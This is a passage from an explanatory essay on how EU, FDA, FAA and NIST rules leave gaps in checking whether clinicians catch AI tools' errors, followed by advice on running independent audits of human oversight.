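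These duties do not apply yet. An EU regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. A model already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission may also limit Article 14 for some products if other EU safety law gives equivalent protection. The same regulation requires organisations to support their staff's AI literacy but not to guarantee any particular level of it. An employer could therefore comply by offering a course without checking whether it worked.

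In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a decision tool only if it counts as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, sets out four criteria that software must meet to fall outside that definition. Software that analyses medical images does not meet them. One criterion requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on those recommendations. A tool can meet this criterion even if busy clinicians never do so. FDA recognises part of this problem. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a law firm's summary, notes that software for time-critical decisions remains a regulated device, and that FDA warns of automation bias particularly when time is short.

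For tools that mark findings on radiology images, FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) describes reader studies, in which doctors read scans with and without the software. Such a study can measure how having the software available affects doctors' performance before the tool is approved, but it can't show how well they will read scans without the software after using it for a year.

FDA also recommends human-factors testing, which checks whether people can use a device safely. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, says FDA still expects tests with representative users from each user group. FDA's 2016 guidance suggested at least 15 people per group. Fifteen may be enough to find a confusing button, but too few to estimate reliably how often people catch errors. If all 15 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level.

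Guidance that FDA began applying in August 2026 covers how much human factors evidence manufacturers have to submit. At a public briefing, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA officials gave the example of software that detects growths in the digestive tract. If the manufacturer changes the detection algorithm but not the interface, users, uses, training or labelling, FDA recommends submitting only a conclusion and a high-level summary on human factors. The officials stressed that the guidance does not affect how manufacturers design their tests. However, a new algorithm can make different errors with the same interface, and doctors who caught the old errors may miss the new ones. A hospital should therefore ask for test results from the new version.

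Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* that manufacturers may be able to submit a rationale instead of a new test, even when a change affects a critical task. The rationale should include objective evidence that existing safeguards still work.

FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, has more specific advice, including appendices on validating performance and evaluating usability. Henry and Forton (2026), who work at the same consultancy, say it contains fairly detailed advice on human factors for AI devices. In early 2026, FDA put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which covers documents it will publish if resources allow.

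Aviation regulators have done more to keep people in practice. In a 2013 safety alert, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to promote manual flying, and its advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) gives advice on keeping up manual skills. Neither document is binding, but since 2019 FAA rules have required airline pilots to train in a simulator for manually controlled arrivals and for flying without reliable airspeed readings, which the pilots tested by Casner and colleagues handled badly. Those pilots had much more trouble navigating without the flight management computer than flying by hand, but the required exercises mostly concern aircraft handling and don't specifically include navigating without the computer.

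The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary and covers all industries. It asks organisations to define, assess and document both operator proficiency and human oversight. AI Frontiers criticises both the framework and Article 14 for calling for human oversight without examining how AI shapes people's decisions, which is a little harsh on NIST. However, the framework sets no pass mark, so an organisation can follow it and still choose a test that fails to detect the harm. The National Academies say such techniques may not be sufficient when machine learning is part of a safety system.

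An organisation could therefore comply with all of these rules without knowing whether its staff catch the tool's errors. It can address this by writing the decision rule into its purchase contract, with a right to cancel if the tool fails.

### Who should run the audit

The auditor should be someone who neither developed nor chose the tool and whose pay doesn't depend on the outcome. A vendor has an interest in a favourable result, and a manager who has just bought the tool may have one too. NIST likewise suggests involving independent assessors or internal experts who did not work on the system as front-line developers. A small hospital may have to use its own staff, but it can still ask an outside statistician to hold the answers and a dated copy of the margins.

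The National Academies propose oversight like that of an institutional review board, the committee that reviews research on human subjects before it begins. Such a board could approve the margins, check that the test cases include some the tool gets wrong, and review the audit again while it runs. It should include someone who represents patients, because a generous margin can harm them.

Auditors need the tool's recommendation for every case, including cases where the operator did not see it, along with the software version, the operators' decisions and the eventual outcomes. Since Article 26 covers only logs that the hospital controls, a vendor that stores the logs on its own servers may be able to refuse access. The hospital should secure access in the contract before it buys the tool. The vendor also needs some protection, such as a rule that the auditor may publish the results but not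 the software's internal design. The vendor should never receive the test cases, because it could then tune the next version to them.

An audit mostly takes staff time. If 80 nurses each spend four hours on a test and the auditor spends 200 hours preparing cases and analysing results, the total is 520 hours, about a third of one person's working year. Ten hospitals that use the same display could share the main test and each run a smaller local check, since workload and staffing affect how closely nurses watch a display. A clinic with three doctors can't run a useful test alone and should rely on a shared one.

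Staff will cooperate with an audit only if they don't expect to be punished for low scores. Otherwise, the least confident nurses may refuse the unaided test, which would distort the results. Individual scores are also too uncertain to justify discipline, as the airport and colonoscopy data showed. The auditor should give managers only group results and keep names separate from scores. There is a precedent in aviation, where an FAA rule bars the agency from using data from voluntary flight-monitoring programmes to punish airlines or their employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

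It would be wrong to keep a nurse's results completely secret if they suggested a danger to patients. Before the test, the hospital and staff representatives should agree on what happens in that case. The auditor could first offer the nurse a confidential second test with enough cases to be reliable, then supervised practice if she needs it. Managers would learn her name only if she refused help or the danger continued. Staff should also see the group results, since they have to work with the tool.
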